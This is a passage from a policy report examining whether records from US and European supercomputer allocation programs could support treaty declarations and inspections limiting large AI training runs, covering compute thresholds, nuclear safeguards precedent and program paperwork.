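# Using supercomputer allocation records to declare and check what computing time was used for

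## What a declaration of supercomputer use must show

A supercomputer is a collection of computers, called nodes, connected closely enough to work on one problem at once. Scientists use them to simulate the climate, the plasma in a fusion reactor or the folding of a protein. Most of the fastest supercomputers now get the bulk of their speed from accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and AI companies train their models on the same kind of chip. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, uses AMD's MI250X accelerator. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents an early design for checking compliance with rules on AI training, and lists the closely related MI250 with Nvidia's A100 and H100 as chips that made large-scale training possible.

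That overlap makes it harder to limit AI training by treaty. Several groups have drafted agreements that would forbid or license training above a certain size, and such a limit has to cover the machines that governments built for science. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists "every supercomputer" among the clusters of chips that states would have to register and open to monitoring. Under such rules, a state that wanted to keep running climate models on its supercomputers would have to show that it was using them for that purpose.

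Allocation programs award time on public scientific supercomputers to projects, usually after peer review. Each project's principal investigator, the researcher who answers for the project, its users and its reports, submits a written proposal. The program sets a budget and collects reports on what the project did. The question is whether these existing records could serve as a declaration. A declaration is a formal statement by a state or facility of what computers it has and what it used them for, which an outside inspectorate can check.

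The programs measure computing time in node-hours. One node-hour is one node reserved for one hour, so a job that holds 500 nodes for six hours uses 3,000 node-hours, whatever it computes. Software called the scheduler assigns each job its nodes and start time. For each run, it writes a job record that lists the user, project, nodes, start time and end time, but not what the job calculated.

Treaty drafts measure computing in FLOP, a different unit from the one in allocation records. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total over a training run measures the run's size (FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures a machine's speed). Anyone comparing allocation records with treaty figures has to convert between the units, using the chips' peak speed and the hardware utilisation, which is the share of that peak that a training run achieves.

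"Training run" covers more than one might expect. Scher and colleagues define it as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Their definition takes in the first large pass over a dataset, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over settings if those searches update the parameters. A university group that trains a small neural network to imitate an expensive weather simulation is therefore doing a training run. It is almost certainly not doing frontier training, which here means training above the amount of computing that an agreement restricts. (The Oak Ridge machine's name is a coincidence.)

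### How large a run has to be

The best-known compute threshold in current law is 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training passes that figure. The threshold places models in a class that the law treats as posing systemic risk, but does not cap training. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments.

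The treaty drafts go further and include prohibitions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification and finds numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

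| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Limits on the speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above the speed of 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
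| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The compute limits in the draft prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand. Frontier is an exascale machine, meaning it can do at least 10^18 operations a second. A machine that sustained exactly that speed on a training run would reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days, 10^25 in about four months and 10^27 in roughly 32 years. The true times could be several times shorter, because AI training uses lower-precision numbers than most simulations do, and accelerators process those faster. Even so, a single machine would need years to exceed the limit in the loosest draft, while two weeks of diverted time would be enough to violate the strictest.

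The speed limits in the last column apply to a machine regardless of how it is used. An exascale machine exceeds the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path* even if it never runs a job. A declaration of use matters instead for limits on the total computing in a run.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at about 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about 3×10^24 for DeepSeek-V3 and 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of 2025. Developers publish few figures for their largest runs, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán that the compute used for frontier training grows four- to fivefold a year. If that pace held from 2024, the largest runs of 2026 would use around 2×10^26 FLOP, which would take more than six years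 at 10^18 operations a second. A public supercomputer is therefore a poor place to train a record-breaking model, and the more realistic worry is a run near the lower thresholds.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration of supercomputer use must be correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, builds its whole scheme on these two tests, starting from a framework that nuclear inspectors use.

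A hypothetical supercomputer delivers ten million node-hours in a year, and its operator declares six million for climate models and four million for fusion. If one million of the fusion hours went to training a language model, the declaration is incorrect, even though its total matches the hours delivered. If both entries are true but the machine delivered eleven million node-hours, the declaration is incomplete. The missing million is the residual, which is the time the machine delivered that no declared project accounts for.

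If the inspectorate has its own figure for how much computing time the machine delivered, it can find undeclared use by subtracting the declared total. To find jobs that were declared under a false description, it has to examine the jobs themselves. Leaving out a whole machine is a worse omission, because the account of the listed machine can be flawless and the subtraction will leave no residual. Baker and colleagues therefore treat these problems separately, with one check for undeclared uses of known clusters and another for undeclared clusters.

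A state that intends to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest check. A state could also split a forbidden run, hiding half under a false project title and half in the residual, so that neither half looks large enough to matter. To counter this, they suggest setting the limit for each check below the limit in the agreement, for example at half of it. With a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP, each check would then have to detect 5×10^23 FLOP.

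### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have worked from states' own records for half a century. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states sign safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a standard text, INFCIRC/153, sets out what those agreements contain. Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up and maintain a system to account for and control all nuclear material under safeguards. The agency then verifies the system's findings, and its verification must include independent measurements and observations.

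The division of labour was deliberate. According to the IAEA, the committee that worked out the text in 1970 wanted a national organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls material accountancy a cornerstone of both the national and international systems. NEI Magazine describes the inspectors' task as verifying that states' reports are correct and complete, which they do mainly by measuring material themselves, with containment and surveillance in support. The check for completeness has its own legal basis in a safeguards statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure safeguards are applied to all such material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, wherever the state has control.

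Much of this transfers to computing. A supercomputing centre already keeps accounts because it has to charge projects for their time, and an inspectorate could start from those accounts and test them. The balance also transfers, since node-hours delivered should equal node-hours declared plus a residual that somebody has to explain. The inventory transfers as well, because chips are physical objects with serial numbers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have states submit a register of their clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and identifiers, and update it at least every 90 days.

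Unlike nuclear material, computing time cannot be measured afterwards. An inspector who doubts a figure for uranium can go back to the store and weigh what is there, but a node-hour is gone once it has passed. The evidence has to come either from something that recorded the job while it ran, such as the scheduler or an electricity meter, or from the files, logs and publications the job left behind. The facility controls most of these sources. Its scheduler's log is the state's own record, and an independent measurement in the nuclear sense would need an instrument that the inspectorate trusted and that was already running when the job ran.

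A second and probably more important difference is that weapons-grade uranium can be distinguished from reactor fuel by measurement, while an hour of training and an hour of climate modelling make the same entry in the ledger. Records of how much computing time was used can therefore do much to show that a declaration for a known machine is complete, but they provide little evidence of whether the stated purposes are true.

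### What proposals for AI verification say about scientific computing

One way to check how past node-hours were used is to make the chips keep a record. In Shavit's design, firmware on each chip pauses the chip at random moments, copies the part of the model in its memory, and stores a short digital fingerprint of the copy. The developer keeps a full transcript of the training. Inspectors sample chips, read the fingerprints and check that the transcript would have produced them. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also expected direct inspection costs to be similar to the IAEA's or lower.

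Shavit's design is difficult to apply to supercomputers. The chips it covers also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell such a job from the training of a neural network. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to go without the logging firmware, and the guarantee would hold only for the chips that a state agreed to have monitored. A national laboratory that runs many simulations would be an obvious candidate for the exemption, which would make it a good place to hide a training run.

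*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", the closest equivalent in the literature to accounting for a supercomputer's computing time over a year. The operator of a data centre records what its chips did, inspectors confirm as many of the entries as they can, and the operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Inspectors might confirm an entry by re-running part of the workload in a data centre that both sides trust. Even an honest entry can understate the computation performed, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5×10^25 on the chips, and a dishonest operator could claim such repetition to hide other work.

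Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about identifying work that has nothing to do with AI. They expect that re-running jobs, reading code or measuring the chips' activity from outside would also distinguish it from AI workloads. They point out that inspectors who are allowed to read the code need no new hardware, though the operator gives up privacy. That loss is very serious for a company guarding a valuable model, but it should matter much less to a university group that plans to publish its method anyway.

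In a short appendix, Baker and colleagues list ways to handle non-AI workloads but do not test them. The party under inspection could move such work to ordinary processors, or do the same task with a neural network, which inspectors could then verify with their AI methods. Failing that, the two sides could develop a verification protocol for the particular scientific workload, or classify it from its code, its patterns of data movement or the layout of the cluster. If the work is not sensitive, they could instead use methods that do not preserve confidentiality. This last option suits open science on a public machine, where inspectors could read proposals and final reports.

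None of these works proposes allocation records as the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in their eight proposals into some thirty categories. They found reporting of compute use in five proposals and the re-running of declared workloads in three, but none of the categories covers the records of scientific allocation programs. Using those records in a declaration is an inference from what the programs already do, and no one has tried it against an unwilling state.

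A proposal is some evidence of what the computing time was used for, because it was written beforehand and, in peer-reviewed programs, people outside the facility have read it. A state that wanted to disguise a training run would have to prepare the disguise early and keep it consistent across the budget, job records and reports. But the reviewers were judging whether the science deserved the time, and nobody asked them whether the applicant was lying about its purpose.

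## What American programs record, from proposal to final report

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), both US Department of Energy (DOE) centres, jointly run the Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) program. According to OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026), INCITE awards up to 60 percent of the available node-hours on Frontier and on Aurora, an exascale machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Researchers from any country can apply, whoever funds them.

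One of the 2026 projects will serve as an example. Sarah Elliott of Argonne leads "Ab Initio Theory Derived High-Fidelity Kinetics Databases", which calculates how fast chemical reactions run in flames, plasmas and the atmosphere. Its budget is 1.2 million node-hours on Aurora. INCITE keeps proposals confidential, so outsiders can read only a one-page fact sheet about the work, but the program's instructions to applicants show what else the project's file should contain. (The instructions for new proposals described here are for 2027 and may differ in detail from the ones Elliott followed.)

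### The proposal

INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* call for a one-page summary and a narrative of at most 15 pages. Typically, about four pages are devoted to why the research matters, six to its goals and methods, and five to the technical case for using so large a machine.

The technical pages would help an inspectorate most. Applicants describe their algorithms, libraries and programming languages, and the runs they plan to make. In *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, Mark Berrill (who manages the program), Bykov and Ghadar advise them to state how many exploratory, big and analysis runs they expect, with the nodes and hours for each. An inspector could compare that plan with the job records, since both give nodes and hours.

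Applicants must also supply scaling data, which show how the running time changes as a job spreads over more nodes. Strong scaling tests keep the problem size fixed as nodes are added, while weak scaling tests increase it with the number of nodes. In a worked example in INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, a fixed-size problem runs 25 times faster on 96 times as many nodes, well short of the ideal 96-fold speedup. INCITE wants measurements from the code the team will use, and discourages data from a related code or an unrelated test problem.

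The facilities want these scaling curves so that they don't waste node-hours on software that scales badly. An inspectorate could also use them to check roughly whether a project ran the code it declared, and ask for an explanation if the project's jobs behaved very differently. The check would be imperfect because INCITE accepts scaling data from other machines when a team has had no access to the one it wants, and research codes change during a project for good reasons.

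The milestone table is probably the most useful document for a declaration. For each milestone, the applicant lists the machine, node-hours, software, tasks, storage needed, dependencies on other milestones, and start and completion dates. In an invented row for a project like Elliott's, the applicant might promise rate constants for 5,000 reactions by the end of June, using 300,000 node-hours on Aurora and a named chemistry code. INCITE will not review a proposal without the table, and it uses the table to track later changes in scope.

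The rest of the file is mostly about people and software. Applicants explain in a management plan who decides how to divide the time among subgroups. Each investigator submits a short biography with a list of collaborators from the past five years. The application form has a separate section for software and the packages it depends on, as well as questions about export controls, proprietary information and computing support from elsewhere.

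### Review and award

For the 2026 awards, 109 external experts sat on the science panels, some of whom work outside the United States. Under the policies for that round (INCITE, 2024), each proposal goes to one primary and two secondary reviewers, and the panels then meet to discuss, rate and rank the proposals. A separate panel on data and AI may also assess a proposal if its subject calls for it.

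Facility staff and other computing specialists carry out a technical assessment alongside the scientific review. At least one representative of each facility reads every proposal, even if it requests only the other facility's machine. These reviewers look at the scaling data and judge whether the software can use the machine efficiently, and they can ask the principal investigator about anything vague.

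An awards committee then selects the projects, and DOE has to approve the result. The committee consists of the directors of the two facilities, their directors of science, the program manager and other senior managers. It often has too little computing time to give out and may cut a request to fit in more projects. The node-hours in the original milestone table can therefore add up to more than the award, so anyone drafting a declaration should ask for the table as it stood after the cut.

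Everyone on a successful project, including the investigators, signs an agreement with the facility. The principal investigator approves each user account. INCITE then publishes the fact sheet, which lists the title, investigators, discipline, machine and node-hours above a summary of the research. The applicant writes the first draft of that summary as part of the proposal, so it is not an independent description.

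INCITE (2026) fact sheets vary a good deal in how much information they include about software. Elliott's names two codes, AutoMech and MESS, and explains what each will do. Andreas Kronfeld of Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, leads a project with 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier. Its sheet gives the method, lattice gauge theory, but no code. An inspector with only the public documents could start checking Elliott's software but would have to ask Kronfeld's team which code it uses.

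Every project also gets a consultant from the facility's staff, who usually has a doctorate and looks after four or five projects at a time. Oak Ridge calls them liaisons and Argonne calls them catalysts. They give scientific and technical help, so they should know fairly well what a team is running. An inspectorate could interview them, though it would have to remember that they work for the facility under inspection.

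### Reports, renewals and sanctions

Once the work starts, the principal investigator reports every quarter on a template from the facility. The reports cover progress on milestones and any publications, awards or presentations. For 2026 INCITE projects such as Elliott's, ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting* sets deadlines of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October for the first three quarters and 1 February 2027 for the end-of-year report. If the project is finishing, a report on the entire award is due on 15 March instead.

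When a quarterly report is more than 30 days late, the Argonne facility stops the principal investigator and all the project's users from submitting jobs. After 90 days it disables their accounts. It lifts the penalties within three business days of receiving the report, and a user can appeal to the facility's director.

A research group that files its reports late can lose access to Aurora, which would make its award useless, so most active projects at Argonne probably have a reasonably complete set of reports. The sanctions apply only to lateness, however, so a team that files a vague report on time keeps its access unless somebody reads the report and objects.

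Projects with awards of two or three years face a stricter check, because they have to apply for renewal each year. In the renewal application, the team has to report the percentage of its node-hours used on each machine, the distribution of job sizes and the number of users. The team links this use to particular results where it can, marks each milestone as completed, in progress or not started, and explains any change of scope. To add a new production code, it has to submit performance data for that code too.

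Outside experts then compare the year's work with the original plan. INCITE has turned down some renewals because the team had made too little progress or had changed its aims so much that the project no longer qualified. This review is about as close as the program comes to checking whether a project did what its team proposed. For 2026, 19 of the 20 teams that applied for renewal received it.

Renewal applications are incomplete evidence of how computing time was used. Teams write them in the middle of the year (the deadline for 2027 was 20 July 2026), so the figures for the remaining months are forecasts. Projects with one-year awards don't have to write them.

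### Why awards do not equal use

A declaration that adds up the node-hours on the fact sheets can count some of them twice. INCITE awards all its time at the start of the year. If a project falls far behind, the facilities can take back part of its budget and give it to another team, after talking to the principal investigator. Suppose a project awarded 1.2 million node-hours uses only 900,000 and a second team receives the rest. Adding the first project's original award to the second project's enlarged one would count 300,000 node-hours twice.

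Projects can also use more than their award. A team that has used its whole allocation may keep submitting jobs, which wait in the queue at reduced priority. This makes sense for a facility that wants to avoid idle nodes, but the policy sets no ceiling on the extra use, so a declared award of a million node-hours is not a firm limit on what the project consumed.

The hours in a declaration therefore have to come from the facility's records of the jobs that ran. The proposal and the award show how many hours the facility expected, and a large gap between expected and declared hours gives an inspector a reason to ask questions.

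### ALCC and discretionary time

Researchers can get time on the same machines in two other ways. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named for DOE's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research, is the department's own program for work that serves its mission. The facilities' directors award the remaining time at their discretion.

| | INCITE | ALCC | Discretionary time |
|---|---|---|---|
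| Nominal share | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Who chooses | Committee of facility managers, with DOE approval | DOE working group | Facility directors |
| External review | Science panels | Outside experts | No external panel |
| Award period | Calendar year, but from 1 February in 2027 | July to June | Rolling |
| Size of award on Frontier or Aurora | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | At most 2 million node-hours | Up to thousands of node-hours |
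| Unused time | Facilities may reassign it | Scheduled cuts in November and March | No schedule in INCITE's overview |
| Reports at Argonne | Quarterly and final | Quarterly and final | Not on ALCF's list of reporting duties |

The shares are nominal because the rules allow "up to" 60 percent for INCITE and 10 percent for discretionary time, while DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offers 10 to 30 percent through ALCC. For the year from July 2026, the call estimated ALCC's share at 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, and listed 1 million on Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lists 750,000 for Polaris. The year before, DOE Office of Science's *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time* (2025) announced awards to 56 ALCC projects.

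The different calendars complicate an annual declaration. A declaration for 2026 has to cover the second half of one ALCC year, the first half of the next, and discretionary projects that could have started in any week. Assigning an ALCC award of a million node-hours to either calendar year requires job records that show when the team used the time.

ALCC's proposal resembles INCITE's, with a 15-page narrative and a milestone table. The DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* also requires applicants to name the program manager or sponsor who supports the research, and to say whether the project has or has had other computing allocations. Both answers would help an inspectorate. An inspector could contact the sponsor as someone outside the research team, although for many projects that person will also be a DOE official.

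The DOE Office of Science cuts unused ALCC time on a published schedule. Under its *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 10 percent of its budget by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of what remains, and one that has used between 10 and 25 percent loses 15 percent of it. On 1 March 2027, projects that have used less than 25 percent lose half of what remains, and those between 25 and 50 percent lose a quarter. For example, a team with a million node-hours that had used 80,000 by November would lose 230,000 of the 920,000 left. Investigators can ask for an exemption in writing. These cuts should leave a dated record of changes to each budget, which INCITE's case-by-case policy does not guarantee.

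Discretionary awards have the least paperwork. Many go to teams that want to test their software before applying to INCITE, and awards of a few thousand node-hours are too small to be a concern. But the discretionary tenth of the machine's time also covers the facilities' strategic projects, which the directors judge by strategic impact and feasibility, without a panel of outside scientists.

### Checking the 2026 figures

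DOE announced the 2026 INCITE awards on 17 November 2025, and Berrill and colleagues gave fuller statistics in their webinar for the next round. Both sources list 75 projects, but the announcement from INCITE (2025) gives 143 proposals and 14 awards to early-career researchers, while the webinar gives 142 and 13. Neither source explains the differences. They hardly matter for science policy, but an inspectorate would want to know why an official count of awards had changed by one.

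The webinar's figures for each machine allow a closer check.

| | Frontier | Aurora | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 50 | 37 | 15 |
| Node-hours requested | 82 million | 53 million | 6.9 million |
| Node-hours awarded | 37 million | 29.3 million | 2.45 million |
| Average award, as published | 827,000 | 871,000 | 204,000 |
| Awarded hours divided by projects | 740,000 | 792,000 | 163,000 |

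The requests add up to 141.9 million node-hours, which matches the announcement's "more than 141 million". Dividing requests by awards gives the webinar's oversubscription rates of about 2.2 for Frontier, 1.8 for Aurora and 2.8 for Polaris. However, the published average for each machine is higher than the total divided by the number of projects, by about a quarter on Polaris, so the totals are safer to use.

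The project counts contain another mismatch. According to the webinar, 3 projects hold time on all three machines, 15 on Frontier and Aurora, 1 on Frontier and Polaris, and 11 on Aurora and Polaris. Removing the double counting from the 102 awards on individual machines leaves 69 projects, six short of 75. Probably only five of those 11 projects also had Aurora time and the other six had Polaris alone, which would bring the total to 75. This would also fit the announcement, which lists a project on extreme weather with time only on Polaris.

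Documents can also name different principal investigators for the same project. The announcement, which OLCF also posted, lists Anouar Benali of the company Qubit Pharmaceuticals as the recipient of 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to study riboswitches, small RNA structures that turn genes on and off. The project's fact sheet names Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as principal investigator and does not list Benali. INCITE allows a change of investigator if the team gives its reasons to the program manager, so this could well be an ordinary handover. A declaration should give the investigator's name with a date and keep any earlier names.

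None of these errors suggests deceit. They come from open programs with no reason to hide anything, and an inspectorate should expect about this level of error in honest records. The best way to avoid such errors is to build the declaration from the individual awards and compare the sum with the published totals, rather than copying the totals from a slide.

An ordinary Frontier award is in the region of the strictest draft limit, 10^24 FLOP, so a single project with a false description might be enough to break it. Frontier has 9,856 nodes and a peak speed of about 2×10^18 FLOP/s in double precision, the arithmetic that many simulations need. One node-hour therefore provides at most 7.3×10^17 FLOP at that precision, and the average award of 740,000 node-hours provides at most about 5.4×10^23. For AI training, lower precision would raise that figure and hardware utilisation would reduce it.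 If INCITE's 37 million node-hours are 60 percent of the time on Frontier, the discretionary tenth is about 6 million node-hours, or more than 4×10^24 FLOP at the same peak.

INCITE planned to notify investigators of its 2027 awards in November 2026, but no public list had been found by early December. The program no longer offers time on Polaris. The 2026 awards covered the calendar year, but the 2027 awards start on 1 February, so anyone accounting for January 2027 will need to ask the facilities which budget that month's jobs belong to.

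### Matching documents to the fields of a declaration

For each project, a declaration of use would need to list who did the work, why, with which code, when, how much computing time it took, and what resulted. The programs already collect most of this information, but in different documents and at different times.

| Field | Where to find it | What the public can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
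| Who | Proposal, user accounts | Principal investigator and co-investigators | Fact sheets omit ordinary users |
| What purpose | Summary and narrative | Short research summary | The applicant wrote it |
| Which code | Software list, scaling data, milestone table | Code names on some fact sheets | Teams can change or add codes |
| How much time, planned | Milestone table, award | Award for each machine | Later cuts and transfers |
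| How much time, used | Job records, renewal application | Nothing for each project | Renewal figures cover part of a year |
| When | Job records, milestone dates | Award year | Milestone dates are forecasts |
| With what result | Quarterly and final reports, publications | Publications | Papers may appear long after the jobs |

The milestone table is the best starting point because each row already links a purpose to a code, a number of node-hours and a pair of dates. A drafter could keep the rows, replace planned hours with hours used, and attach the reports and papers that resulted from each. This should take much less work than writing a new description of every project.

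Replacing the hours is the difficult step, because the scheduler records which project ran a job but not which milestone it was for. A facility can therefore confirm that Elliott's project used, say, 1.1 million node-hours, but cannot tell from the job records how many went to each set of reactions. In the renewal application, teams need only connect hours to results where possible. If an agreement required more, the simplest remedy would be for users to label each job with a milestone when they submit it.

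### Obstacles to using the files

INCITE promises applicants that it will not publicly release any part of a proposal without the principal investigator's permission. Facility staff may look at proposals to compile statistics, but the policy does not mention foreign inspectors. The program could make consent to inspection a condition of applying for future awards, but it would have to ask each investigator who already has an award.

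This obstacle looks manageable. INCITE already shows proposals to outside experts, including some from other countries, under nondisclosure agreements, and an inspectorate could work under similar terms. The files should also contain few state secrets, because DOE does not allow classified information, or information about developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, on these machines.

Proprietary work is harder to check. A company may use INCITE time for results it wants to keep private if it pays the full cost. Its project goes through the same peer review and has the same duty to report. But INCITE forbids proprietary information in the proposal on its submission site. An applicant who thinks the reviewers need such information has to arrange a nondisclosure agreement and send the information separately, so the standard file may lack the details an inspector most wants. A paying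 company also doesn't have to publish in the open literature, as other INCITE users are expected to, which can leave the "result" field almost empty.

ALCC is stricter about proprietary work. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ* rules out projects that need a proprietary user agreement, though industrial partners can do some proprietary work if they release a meaningful set of results.

INCITE also does not track applications to other allocation programs. It discourages researchers from submitting the same proposal twice, mainly to spare reviewers the extra work, and usually learns of duplicates only by chance. The application form asks about other computing support, but the answers are self-reported. A team could therefore split a forbidden run across programs. It cannot transfer Frontier hours to Aurora, but it can copy a partly trained model from one machine to the other and continue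 training there. To detect this, an inspectorate would need the lists from all the programs and a common way to identify people and projects across them.

In its questionnaire for review panels, INCITE asks whether the problem is important, the method sound, the team qualified and the request reasonable, but not whether the stated purpose is true. The question about the request offers some protection against padding, because a specialist in combustion chemistry would probably notice a request for ten times the node-hours that the calculation needs. But it doesn't protect against a team that describes a real calculation, requests the right amount of time and then runs something else.

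## What PRACE and EuroHPC record

In 2010 the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) began awarding time on supercomputers owned by individual European countries. A few countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, contributed part of the time on their largest machines and continued to allocate the rest themselves. PRACE ran a common peer review to decide which projects could use the contributed time, so a chemist in a country without a large machine could compete for time abroad.

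The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU, European countries and private partners, has since taken over this role with machines it owns or co-owns. Its *Access to EuroHPC Systems* dates its first allocations to April 2021. PRACE remained involved at first. Its experts sat on the working group that drafted the access policy, according to EuroHPC INFRAG, the Joint Undertaking's infrastructure advisory group. LUMI's *Call for resources open for European researchers* directed applicants for time on LUMI, a machine in Finland, to PRACE's peer-review tool. An inspectorate wanting records from those first years might have to ask both bodies.

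### The access modes

The Joint Undertaking now offers eight access modes, four for traditional simulation and four for AI. Applicants can come from universities, companies or public bodies, but their organisation generally has to be in the EU or in a country associated with an EU funding programme. INCITE takes applicants from anywhere. The table combines two sources from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. These are a set of slides, *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), and a later guide, *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

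| Mode | Intended for | Award | Length | Decision within | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Scale | High-impact research in any field | 100,000 to 3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months | Scientific and technical experts |
| Regular | Large projects in any field | 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months | Scientific and technical experts |
| Development | Writing and improving code | 800 to 4,500 node-hours | Up to 12 months | 3 weeks | Technical check only |
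| Benchmark | Testing code before a larger application | 200 to 2,500 node-hours | Up to 3 months | 3 weeks | Technical check only |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month | AI and technical experts |
| AI, Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3 to 12 months | 2 weeks | Industry innovation group |
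| AI, Fast Lane | Companies that know supercomputers | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days | Technical check only |
| AI, Playground | Newcomers | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days | Technical check only |

The ranges are wide, so averages give a better idea of a typical award. By November 2024, according to EuroHPC JU figures presented at a Portuguese conference, 75 Extreme Scale projects had received 63 million node-hours, or about 840,000 each, and 189 Regular projects had received 26 million, or about 138,000 each. These totals mix nodes that have accelerators with nodes that have only ordinary processors, and an inspectorate would care far more about the accelerated ones. Awards on accelerated nodes are smaller. Late-2025 slides from IT4Innovations list maximums of 150,000 node-hours on LUMI's accelerated nodes and 220,000 on those of Leonardo in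 Italy or JUPITER in Germany.

The industrial AI modes use a different unit, the GPU-hour, which is one hour on a single accelerator. Leonardo has four accelerators in each accelerated node, so the largest possible Large Scale award, 2.4 million GPU-hours, would equal 600,000 node-hours. That award would provide about 10^24 FLOP, the strictest draft limit on training, if it ran on A100 chips, the kind Leonardo uses, at 40 percent hardware utilisation. Such awards would matter most to an AI agreement, yet they get some of the quickest reviews. A company can get a decision in two weeks, while a climate group asking for an Extreme Scale award waits up to six months.

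The Joint Undertaking also invites AI training. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) includes foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) and large language models in the work it supports. According to slides from Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics, AI in science can receive up to 25 percent of the Joint Undertaking's computing time and industrial AI up to 30 percent. A state hosting one of these machines could hardly declare that nobody had trained AI on it, so it would have to declare that each training run stayed under the agreed limit, which is harder to show.

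### The proposal and its reviewers

A European proposal consists of an online form and a Project Scope and Plan. According to a guide for users at the University of Stuttgart, an application is about ten pages long, and applicants should know their algorithms and parallel performance in detail. IT4Innovations also tells applicants to justify the request with scientific milestones. The plan probably contains much of what an inspectorate would look for in INCITE's milestone table, though perhaps not in rows that link each result to a code and a number of node-hours.

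The scaling data may be easier to check than in the American programs. Benchmark Access lets teams test their code on a EuroHPC machine so that they can include the results in a later application for Regular or Extreme Scale time (EuroHPC JU, 2025). These tests leave their own job records. An inspector who doubted a scaling curve could ask the operator for the records of the jobs that produced it and compare their nodes and running times with the figures in the proposal.

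EuroHPC JU (2024) gives the fullest account of a review, in its call details for an AI mode that it has since replaced. The peer-review office first checks the paperwork. The hosting entity, the organisation that runs the machine, then decides whether the project is technically feasible, and can reject it outright. Two independent experts score the proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the work plan. A proposal needs at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. Proposals that pass receive time in order of arrival until the round's supply runs out.

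The last stage is different for Regular Access because more teams compete for more time. An Access Resource Committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals and recommends awards, according to the call from EuroHPC JU (2025). The Joint Undertaking's Governing Board then approves the selection. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists such a decision for Regular Access on 27 July 2026 and another for Extreme Scale on 17 November. These dates fit the spring deadlines. An inspectorate could compare each round's list of awards with the board's dated decision, and a project added to the list later would not appear in the decision.

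As in the United States, reviewers don't have to check whether the stated purpose is true, and in the Playground and Fast Lane modes they have hardly any time to do so. Under the 2024 call, applicants must promise not to use their results for military purposes, so concealing a military use behind another stated purpose would breach the terms.

### Reports, penalties and unused time

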